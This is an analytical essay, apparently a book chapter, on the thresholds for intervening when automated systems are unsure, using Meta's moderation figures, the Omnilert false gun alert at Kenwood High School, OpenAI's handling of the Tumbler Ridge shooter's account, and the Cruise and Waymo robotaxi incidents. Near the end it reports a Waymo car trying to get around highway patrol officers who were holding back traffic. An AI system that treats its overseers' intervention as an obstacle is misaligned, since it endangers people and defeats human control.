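The middle rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The last row comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

The 75% fall in mistakes looks much larger than the fall in the share of removals that were wrong, from 10–20% to 8–9%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one covers the United States and the other the whole world, and Meta published no global precision figure before the third quarter of 2025. A count of mistakes can also fall faster than the error rate because the platform removes less. SMEX, a digital rights group, makes this criticism of Meta's early results.

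In a hypothetical example, a platform removes 1,000 posts, 15% of them wrongly. It then raises its threshold for removal and removes 500, 7.5% of them wrongly. Wrongful removals fall by 75%, from 150 to about 38, but correct removals also fall, from 850 to about 462. The change spares about 112 harmless posts and leaves up about 388 more harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is more than about 3.4 times as bad as leaving up a harmful post. User reports would catch some of the 388, but any fall in wrongful removals still has to be weighed against the harm from the posts left up.

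Even 90% precision leaves many mistakes. Meta counted 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 570,000 a day, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

Violent and graphic content made up about three times as large a share of Facebook views in mid-2026 as in late 2024. Meta attributed part of the early rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It is hard to say how much of the later rise was real. The largest jump coincided with the new labeling procedures, and Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence starting with its next reports, which makes the newest figures harder to compare with older ones.

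Other kinds of violation changed less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, after Meta used language models to find more of it.

For all of these figures, Meta wrote the rules, drew the samples and judged the posts. Outsiders cannot recheck removed posts because they can no longer see them. When Meta loosens a rule, posts that the rule used to forbid no longer count toward measured prevalence, although the people those posts target may be no better off.

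### What outsiders could count

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). Social Media Today reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000.

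Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that an AI classifier with an accuracy of about 79% sorted the comments, so the exact counts are doubtful. But classification errors would affect both periods and do not easily explain a fourfold rise. A better alternative explanation is that Meta also began showing people more political content, which could have brought more hostile readers to politicians' pages. The study cannot separate this effect from that of weaker enforcement. Violent threats are also among the severe violations that Meta was supposed to keep looking for.

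This result is compatible with Meta's nearly flat figures for the prevalence of bullying. The abusive comments rose from about 1.3 to 4.3 a day for each politician, a large increase for the politician but far too small to noticeably change an average over everything people view on Facebook.

In June 2025 the advocacy groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out published a survey of about 7,000 active users of Meta's platforms. Ninety-two percent said they were concerned about increasing harmful content and felt less protected from it, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. The survey is weak evidence about how much the content changed, because it recorded feelings and its sponsors were campaigning against Meta's new policy. The groups' request for an independent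 review, in UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*, would address the problem that Meta is evaluating its own work.

### The argument over the change

Supporters see wrongful removal as a serious harm that Meta tolerated for too long. FIRE, a free-speech organization, welcomed the reduction in false positives. In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, Inserra (2025) praised both the looser rules and the effort to make fewer mistakes. Inserra is a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute and used to work on content policy at Meta.

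The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported part of the change. It was encouraged that Meta admitted its automated systems made mistakes, some of which had censored LGBTQ+ content. But it condemned the new rules for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. These positions are consistent because Meta can require stronger evidence that a post breaks a rule without weakening the rule.

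The Oversight Board has criticized Meta for both kinds of error. According to InnovationAus, in its first rulings after the change, the board upheld Meta's decisions to leave up some posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but ordered the company to remove posts with racist slurs. It later overturned Meta's decision to leave up a faked video of a British politician that contained hate speech against refugees (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

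Both errors also appeared in the Board's 2026 case on account bans. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images with a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta found these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know and then complained again. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized Meta for leaving her at risk for so long.

The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case that met its terms, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content, and others could not find a working way to appeal. Because people with grievances are the most likely to write in, the comments can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are. They do show how much more harm a mistaken intervention can do when it removes an account and its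 owner's contacts as well as a post.

Wrongful suspensions continued into the autumn of 2026. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta eventually explained that its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. A higher threshold for judging posts would not have prevented the mistake, because the suspension came from a separate system.

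The Oversight Board (2026) asked why the account was not in Meta's cross-check program, which requires human review before the company acts against certain important accounts. Such a program is a reasonable response to the serious harm some mistakes cause, since restoring an account after the event does not give it back its audience. But it protects only accounts that someone has listed in advance.

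Meta is trying to reduce its remaining mistakes with better AI. It reports that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If so, they reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, which changing the threshold for removal cannot do. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the *Guardian* the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Both accounts could be true, because average results can improve while results in some languages get worse.

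### Who bears each mistake

The threshold formula treats the two kinds of loss as if one party suffered both. A user whose post is wrongly removed loses a chance to speak, and perhaps income, while the target of an abusive post suffers if it stays up. The company that sets the threshold bears neither loss directly, though it may lose users or advertisers.

Suppose someone whose account Meta wrongly banned considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation, which gives a removal threshold of 80%. A politician who receives daily threats might consider a missed violation four times as bad as a wrongful removal, which gives a threshold of 20%. They disagree about every post scored between 20% and 80%, even if they both trust the score completely. Averaging their ratios would give a single threshold, but no reason why the politician should put up with more threats so that a stranger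 can post more freely.

Using different thresholds for spam, insults and threats reduces the disagreement but doesn't end it. Meta also treats teenagers differently from adults, and continues to hide bullying from them without waiting for a report. This protects teenagers while barely limiting what adults can say to each other.

Sometimes the same group is harmed both by posts that are left up and by wrongful removals. JNS's *The data makes it undeniable*, an opinion article, cites an Anti-Defamation League count in which antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to 29.9 after the change. The article also accuses Facebook of removing accounts that document antisemitism and Jewish history. Changing the threshold would reduce one of these harms but increase the other, so such a group would benefit more from a more accurate classifier.

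### Showing a post to fewer people

Reducing a post's reach is a middle course between removing it and leaving it alone. Whether it is better than both depends on how the losses shrink as the audience gets smaller.

Suppose removing a harmless post and leaving up a harmful one are equally bad, each with a loss of 1. If these are the only two options, the platform should remove a post when *p*, the chance that it is harmful, is above 50%. Now suppose the platform can also reduce the post's reach, which prevents 80% of the harm. If this harms the author of a harmless post 80% as much as removal would, its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from removing the post and leaving it up, so it is never better than both.

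But the author may lose much less than that. The post still exists, friends can still find it, and the platform can restore its reach later. If the loss to a harmless author is only 40% of the loss from removal, the expected loss from reducing reach is

0.4(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*

Reducing a post's reach causes a smaller loss than leaving the post alone when *p* is above 33%, and a smaller loss than removing it when *p* is below 75%. The platform should therefore reduce the reach of posts whose *p* is between those two values.

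The method suits harm that grows with the audience, such as the harm from a false rumor. It does much less for someone who receives a threat, because the threat does its damage once that person reads it.

Mistakes of this kind are also harder to discover. Meta's precision figure covers only removals, and a user who still sees their post in its usual place may never learn there is anything to appeal. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was limiting the sharing of some of his posts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. According to Wallace, the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* then reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that his opponent's had not.

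## Two decisions about calling the police

Calling the police can be harder to undo than removing a post, because the overseer hands the case to armed people who know less about it and may be unable to call them back. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on high school students after an AI system flagged a boy holding a bag of chips as possibly armed, even though staff had already canceled the alert. Four months earlier, OpenAI had decided not to tell Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people.

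### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, a program that searches security camera images for guns. The school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. When the program flags an object, trained staff in the safety department look at the image and validate or cancel the alert. If they validate it, the department calls the police. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only for their information.

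On October 20, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with teammates after football practice. The times below come from the school system.

| Time | What happened | What those involved knew |
|---|---|---|
| **7:04 p.m.** | Omnilert sends an alert to 15 people | The program had flagged a possible gun |
| **7:05–7:06** | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the police department cancel the alert | They had checked the image and saw no threat |
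| **7:17** | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | The principal had not noticed the cancellation |
| **7:23** | The first officer arrives | The report was of a suspicious person with a weapon |

### What investigators found and what the students allege

The Banner, a Baltimore news organization, reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the words announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing those words only after police had cleared the school grounds.

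School officials said administrators had received training in person before the system went live, but they had no attendance records to prove it. The investigators recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

They found no bias in the software, which looks at objects and not at a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and has questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding does not cover the people who acted on the alert, so it cannot resolve his question.

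In November 2026, Allen and three teammates sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) summarizes their complaint, which no court has yet tested. They allege that the software identified an object as a gun with 90% confidence, and that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it on. They also allege that at least six police cars came, and that officers with guns drawn made all four students kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. The principal's statement after the incident mentioned a search of only one student, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

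The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking and canceling alerts. According to The Banner, the police said shortly after the incident that officers had responded proportionally to the information they had.

Omnilert has apologized for the fear the students felt, but according to the complaint it also said the process had "functioned as intended." That claim is defensible if the company's job ends when it passes a possible threat to a person for review, but not if the process includes keeping armed police away from false alarms. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), law professor Michele Gilman says that the students' lawyers must prove a direct link between the product and the harm, but that later mistakes by officials don't necessarily excuse the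 company.

The complaint also says, citing the inspector general, that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. The Banner reports more narrowly that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts required a call to the police. The two claims can differ because the software might correctly spot an officer's gun, which wouldn't require a call. Neither figure proves that the detector is badly set, because guns at schools are rare and checking an image takes little time. But on either figure, an unchecked alert is very weak grounds for sending armed officers.

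### Why a correct review failed to stop the response

The reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal's call and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. But their cancellation went out as a second text message, and anyone who opened the original alert could still see the image and act on it.

Only one recipient has to act on an alert, but all of them have to notice a cancellation sent this way. If each of 15 recipients independently has a 99% chance of noticing it, the chance that all 15 do is only 86%. With three recipients, it is 97%. Most people who miss a cancellation won't call the police, but over thousands of alerts, someone eventually may.

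The principal also had a separate route to the police. Officially, only the safety department could request a response, but the principal contacted the school's officer, who contacted the precinct, and neither step required anyone to ask the reviewers what they had decided. The police department had the correct information, since its own facilitator had helped cancel the alert and ten of the 15 recipients worked there, but the officers who went to the school apparently did not have it.

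The doubt about the alert was also lost as the information was passed on. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, the principal's text to the school officer reportedly described the object as "maybe not" a gun. Six minutes later, the first officer arrived in response to a report of a person with a weapon.

Suppose 1% of alerts show a real gun, and reviewers cancel 5% of the real alerts and 99% of the false ones. The chance that a cancelled alert shows a real gun is then about 1 in 2,000. An officer who hears only that someone has a weapon will reasonably assume a far higher chance. The police can therefore be right that the officers acted appropriately given what they knew, even though the department as a whole had good reason not to send them.

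### Calling off a response

The school system responded mainly with retraining and reminders. These may help, but even a well-trained person can overlook a text message while enlarging a picture. A more reliable cancellation would change the alert itself, so anyone who opened it would see it was no longer active.

*Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also recommends that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and that the designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The check at dispatch looks the most useful, because it would take only seconds and would work no matter who made the call. It would also have to cover calls to local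 precincts, since the call at Kenwood went to one.

Binding cancellations are also dangerous, because they make the reviewers' mistakes final. In the example above, reviewers wrongly cancel one in 20 alerts about real guns. Someone with new evidence, such as seeing a gun in person or hearing a shot, must therefore be able to call the police at once without asking permission. A sensible rule would send someone who only disagrees about the same image back to the reviewers. The principal at Kenwood had only the footage the reviewers had already judged.

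Officers already on their way can also receive a correction by radio. If the attack is real, people could die while the cars wait for someone to answer the phone. The officers could instead keep driving while a dispatcher checks the alert, and arrive knowing that three people had found no threat.

### The account OpenAI closed

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before dying by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

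| Date | What happened | Who knew about the chats |
|---|---|---|
| **June 2025** | OpenAI flags the account, considers a report to the police, and bans the account without making one | OpenAI's reviewers and, by some accounts, its leaders |
| **After the ban** | Van Rootselaar has a second ChatGPT account | OpenAI disclosed this account only after the shooting |
| **February 10, 2026** | The shooting | |
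| **After the shooting** | OpenAI contacts the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | OpenAI and the police |
| **February 26, 2026** | OpenAI announces that its revised rules would have sent the chats to the police | |
| **September 21, 2026** | British Columbia sues OpenAI in San Francisco | |

OpenAI found the account through automated tools and human investigation aimed at misuse "in furtherance of violent activities," according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The conversations described violent scenarios. The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered referring the account to the RCMP but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. That threshold was an "imminent and credible risk," according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months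 before attack* (2026), which relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that the company considered calling the police, but they emphasize different parts of how it decided. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's account of the *Journal*'s reporting, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit, alleging that safety staff recommended a report and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them. The allegation rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*.

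The province is seeking damages to pay for recovery. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, has complained that OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Outsiders cannot judge how close the messages came to the threshold without seeing them, but the lawsuit may bring them into evidence.

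### A standard that requires imminent harm

Under a rule that requires a credible and imminent risk, reviewers must judge both how likely an attack is and how soon it might come. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI closed the account, so the reviewers could have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025.

When harm is distant, an overseer is justified in waiting for better evidence only if it keeps watching. OpenAI judged that the danger was not yet close enough to report, but it also closed the user's account, which cut off the evidence the account had been providing.

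The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI disclosed in a letter to the Canadian government, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. If she discussed the attack there, better detection of banned users might have mattered more than a lower threshold for calling the police. Otherwise, finding the account would have added little to the evidence from June.

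In the same letter, OpenAI wrote that it would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised further steps to satisfy the federal government, whose ministers had described an earlier meeting with it as disappointing, according to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

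### What one missed attack can show

After a shooting, the warning signs look obvious because everyone knows which account to read. In June 2025, the reviewers saw that account among others with violent conversations, and most people who write about violence never attack anyone. Whether OpenAI should have reported the account depends on how many others looked just as worrying but were not followed by an attack.

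Suppose reports to the police prevent half of the attacks they warn of. The table shows how bad an attack must be, relative to a needless report, before it makes sense to report every account of this kind.

| Similar accounts for each one that leads to an attack | Chance of an attack | Reporting is worthwhile if an attack is at least this many times as bad as a needless report |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 1% | About 200 |
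| **1,000** | 0.1% | About 2,000 |
| **10,000** | 0.01% | About 20,000 |

Few people would doubt that a school shooting is more than 200 times as bad as a needless police visit. Whether it is more than 20,000 times as bad depends on what happens during the visits. If police killed someone on one visit in 10,000, reporting all the accounts in the last row would still save about four lives for each person police killed, assuming an attack as deadly as the one in Tumbler Ridge. But it would also send police to 9,999 people who were not going to attack anyone, and some of those visits could resemble the one at Kenwood.

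The assumption that reports prevent half of attacks is also a guess. To prevent an attack, police would have to identify the user, have legal grounds to act and then do something that lasted for months. If reports prevented only 5% of attacks, every ratio in the table would be ten times as high.

OpenAI can count the accounts that its reviewers considered reporting and did not, but it would need police records to learn how many of those users later became violent. Even a rough estimate would be better evidence about the old threshold than the details of one terrible case. OpenAI's statement that it would now report the account is weak evidence that the old rule was wrong, because a company can always redraw a rule to include a case whose outcome it knows. A fairer test of the new rule is how many other people OpenAI reports under it and what the police find.

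The view of the employees who reportedly wanted to call the police is better evidence, because they formed it before the attack. Its strength depends on how often they wanted to report an account. Their concern about this one was a strong signal if they recommended five reports that year, but a much weaker one if they recommended 500.

The same caution applies to Kenwood. One frightening false alarm does not show that the schools should have set the detector to flag fewer objects. County councilman Julian Jones said that the school system and police had shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, though their joint statement gave no details. Failing to pass on the cancellation, however, was a mistake given the information available that evening, and would have been one even if the police had never arrived.

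### How many people must agree

One person who had missed a text message was able to bring armed police to Kenwood. If British Columbia's account is right, several people at OpenAI wanted to call the police, but their support was insufficient. Rules about who must agree change the effective threshold for intervening, even when the numerical threshold stays the same.

Suppose three reviewers judge each case independently. Each would report 60% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones.

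| Who must want a report | Dangerous cases reported | Harmless cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one reviewer** | 94% | 14% |
| **At least two** | 65% | 0.7% |
| **All three** | 22% | 0.01% |

Letting any reviewer call the police makes sense when the danger is serious enough to justify many needless reports. Requiring two reviewers to agree catches slightly more dangerous cases than a reviewer working alone, with about a seventh of the false reports. The gain would be smaller in practice, because people who read the same messages or look at the same blurred image tend to make the same mistakes.

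If senior executives have a veto, more people have to agree, and the executives may have read less of the evidence and have the company's reputation and legal exposure to consider. Those interests could push a decision either way. A company could limit their influence by having someone outside management decide disputed cases and by recording the reasons whenever an executive overrules the reviewers.

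### Privacy, safety and steps short of the police

The argument for more reporting is that a chatbot company may be the only one to see a plan before someone carries it out. The harm from carrying out the plan is also permanent, while the harm from most needless reports fades. Other professions accept a similar duty. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean warning them or the police.

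But a therapist has met the patient, while a company reads text from a stranger who may be writing a thriller, testing the software or describing unwanted thoughts to get help. People who fear a police visit may stop confiding in a chatbot, including some it might have persuaded to seek care. When a company has more than a billion users, even a low rate of mistaken reports would affect many of them. A police visit can also make things worse for someone in a mental health crisis. These objections are strongest against reports based on disturbing language alone, and much weaker when a user names a target and describes getting a weapon.

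OpenAI also had options besides calling the police or closing the account. It could have kept the account open but refused to discuss violence, assigned people to read new messages, and reported the user if the danger grew. This would have preserved the evidence, but it would have meant closely monitoring someone who might have been harmless. It would also have been hard to defend if the user had attacked while the company was watching.

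The company could also contact a parent, especially if the user may be a minor, as Van Rootselaar may still have been in June 2025. A parent can lock up weapons or find treatment. But the company might not know who the parent is, and the call could endanger a child whose family is violent. A crisis counselor could offer help with less risk, though the user could ignore the offer.

A less effective response can still have a lower threshold if it does little enough harm. Suppose contact from a counselor does one-hundredth of the harm of a needless police report and prevents a tenth as many attacks. For rare attacks, its threshold is then about a tenth of the threshold for calling the police. If the company should report an account at a 1% chance of an attack, it should offer a counselor at about 0.1%.

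A company could also ask the police for a welfare check and state what it does not know, such as whether the user has a weapon or a target. Officers would then be less likely to arrive expecting a gunman, provided that everyone who passed on the request included these uncertainties.

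## Driverless cars that stop when unsure

A driverless car that stops to check may be standing in traffic, whereas police officers can keep driving to a call while a dispatcher checks the facts. When the car cannot safely continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a state in which it is unlikely to cause or suffer a crash, usually by stopping. It can also send a remote worker a request for instructions and wait for the answer.

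The overseer is partly software that monitors for faults and collisions and can end the trip. A filing by Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, describes five levels of fault and the response to each.

| Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|
| **Harmless** | Finishes its shift |
| **Tolerable fault in a safety system** | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot |
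| **Fault that puts safe driving at risk** | Pulls over and parks at the side of the road |
| **Partial loss of the main driving system** | Slows gradually while steering away from dangerous places, such as intersections |
| **Total loss of the main driving system** | Stops quickly in its lane |

As the faults get worse, the car has less choice about where it stops. With the worst faults, it stops in its current lane.

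### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash and published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

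| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| **−2.9** | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| **−0.78** | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| **−0.25** | The Cruise car's software begins to brake and steer right |
| **0** | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| **0.23** | Its left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| **1.8** | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off |
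| **3.8** | Traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| **5.8** | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| **8.8** | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This seems too favorable to the car. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, and the Nissan had hit the pedestrian two seconds before that point. Two seconds is too short for most human drivers to react to a surprise at night, but software can react faster. The Cruise car had predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would cross its own, but not whether they might hit each other.

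### Why the car moved again

After a more severe collision, Cruise's software brought the car to an emergency stop and kept it where it was. After a less severe one, it made an "outermost lane stop", moving the car to the edge of the road to get away from traffic.

The software estimated the severity of the collision partly from the point of impact, which it estimated from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and selected the outermost lane stop.

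The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed there anyway. But its map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place.

The software made the mistake because it was wrong about where the woman was, not because it failed to recognize a person. After a collision, it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it allowed for having hit someone. Her legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not track them. The car stopped dragging her only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

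By the basic formula, if driving off with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly blocking a lane until someone checks, the car should stay still when the chance that someone is underneath is above about 0.1%. A glimpse of one leg could not justify 99.9% confidence that the road under the car was clear. The anti-lock braking event, which came before the car moved off, was a further warning. A bump in the road can also trigger those brakes, but a bump immediately after a collision with a possible pedestrian is good reason to stay still.

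A remote worker could not have kept the car from moving again, because the first stop was far too short for anyone to respond. Notes from Cruise's internal review record that one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood, and another saw the car already pulling over. Asking for review would have helped only if the car had stayed still until someone answered. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

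### What the regulators learned

On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. The DMV said that the car's second movement had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The cautious wording is reasonable because the Nissan and the first impact had already injured the pedestrian.

The DMV also complained that Cruise had not disclosed the drag and that the department had learned of it from another agency. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the drag before the company briefed regulators the next day. Cruise intended to play the full video and let officials ask questions, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The law firm found poor judgment but no proof of intentional deception.

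Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. These limits affect the findings about Cruise's motives more than the account of the car's movements. That account is based on video and sensor data, although Cruise supplied that too.

### The San Francisco power cut

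On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

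Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes these workers as "fleet response" agents who answer the car's requests for information about a situation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. During the San Francisco outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

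*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

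A human driver at a dark signal normally takes turns with other traffic. The cars waited for permission to do the same, so a minor uncertainty led them to block traffic. The checks may have prevented some collisions, but Waymo has not published how often a worker told a car not to go.

### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo did not disclose how many requests it received or how many people answered them, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose each request takes a worker 30 seconds on average. If requests arrive at random and a share ρ of one worker's capacity is in use, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the worker starts on a request as

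30 seconds × ρ/(1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. The table also shows the wait for a team of 20 who share one queue, which requires a longer formula.

| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, one worker | Average wait, team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| **80%** | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |
| **90%** | 4.5 minutes | 8 seconds |
| **95%** | 9.5 minutes | 23 seconds |
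| **99%** | 50 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

A large team gives much better service but little warning of overload. At 90% of capacity, its average wait is only eight seconds, but 10% more requests would raise that to more than two minutes. A company could therefore get through several small power cuts without noticing that a larger one would overwhelm its staff.

Suppose 600 cars each ask a question every 30 minutes on a normal day. That is 20 requests a minute, and the team can answer 40. In a power cut, each car has a question after every 10 minutes of driving, so requests initially rise to 60 a minute. The backlog grows until about 200 cars are standing still, each for about five minutes at a time. It stops growing there only because waiting cars send no new requests.

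The real situation could be worse than calculated, because a stopped car can block other cars and lead to more requests for help. Unusual scenes may also take workers longer to assess.

How long a review delays a car depends on how many other cars are waiting for one. A check that rarely changes the decision may still be worthwhile on a normal day, when it takes a few seconds, but it is hard to justify when the stopped car blocks an intersection for five minutes.

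### What Waymo changed

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service in the area and had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. This was also a shutdown, but the cars were meant to stop where they would not block emergency vehicles.

Afterward, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

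Giving the cars more information addresses the cause of the surge. In the invented example, if the cars could answer two of every three questions themselves, requests would fall back to 20 a minute and the queue would disappear. Doubling the staff would also clear the queue, but most of the extra workers would have little to do on normal days. Shared information also lets one person confirm a power cut for the whole fleet instead of answering the same question hundreds of times.

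A mistaken message could affect every car at once, so the cars still need to check each intersection for themselves. Crossing more decisively also slightly raises the chance of a missed error at each signal, and Waymo has not published figures on whether the number of crashes at dark signals changed.

### Cars that failed to stop on the freeway

Waymo had the opposite problem on November 5, 2026, when three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back the cars behind them in a traffic break. The officers were acting as overseers, and the car treated their intervention as an obstacle.

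On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but this is weak reassurance because the outcome depended partly on where workers and equipment happened to be.

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on May 18, and that Waymo had taken corrective action. The new incursions since then are good evidence that those measures were insufficient.

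Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had after the incidents in May. As of November 18, it was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets. The California ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

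The DMV removed the cars only from the roads where they had repeatedly failed and left the rest of the service running. If the restriction proved unnecessary, it would only make some trips longer, whereas failing to restrict dangerous cars could kill a construction worker. That difference supports acting before anyone is hurt, even though some trips will move to city streets, which have their own risks.

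### How safe the cars are overall

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than it estimates human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three instead of an expected 58.

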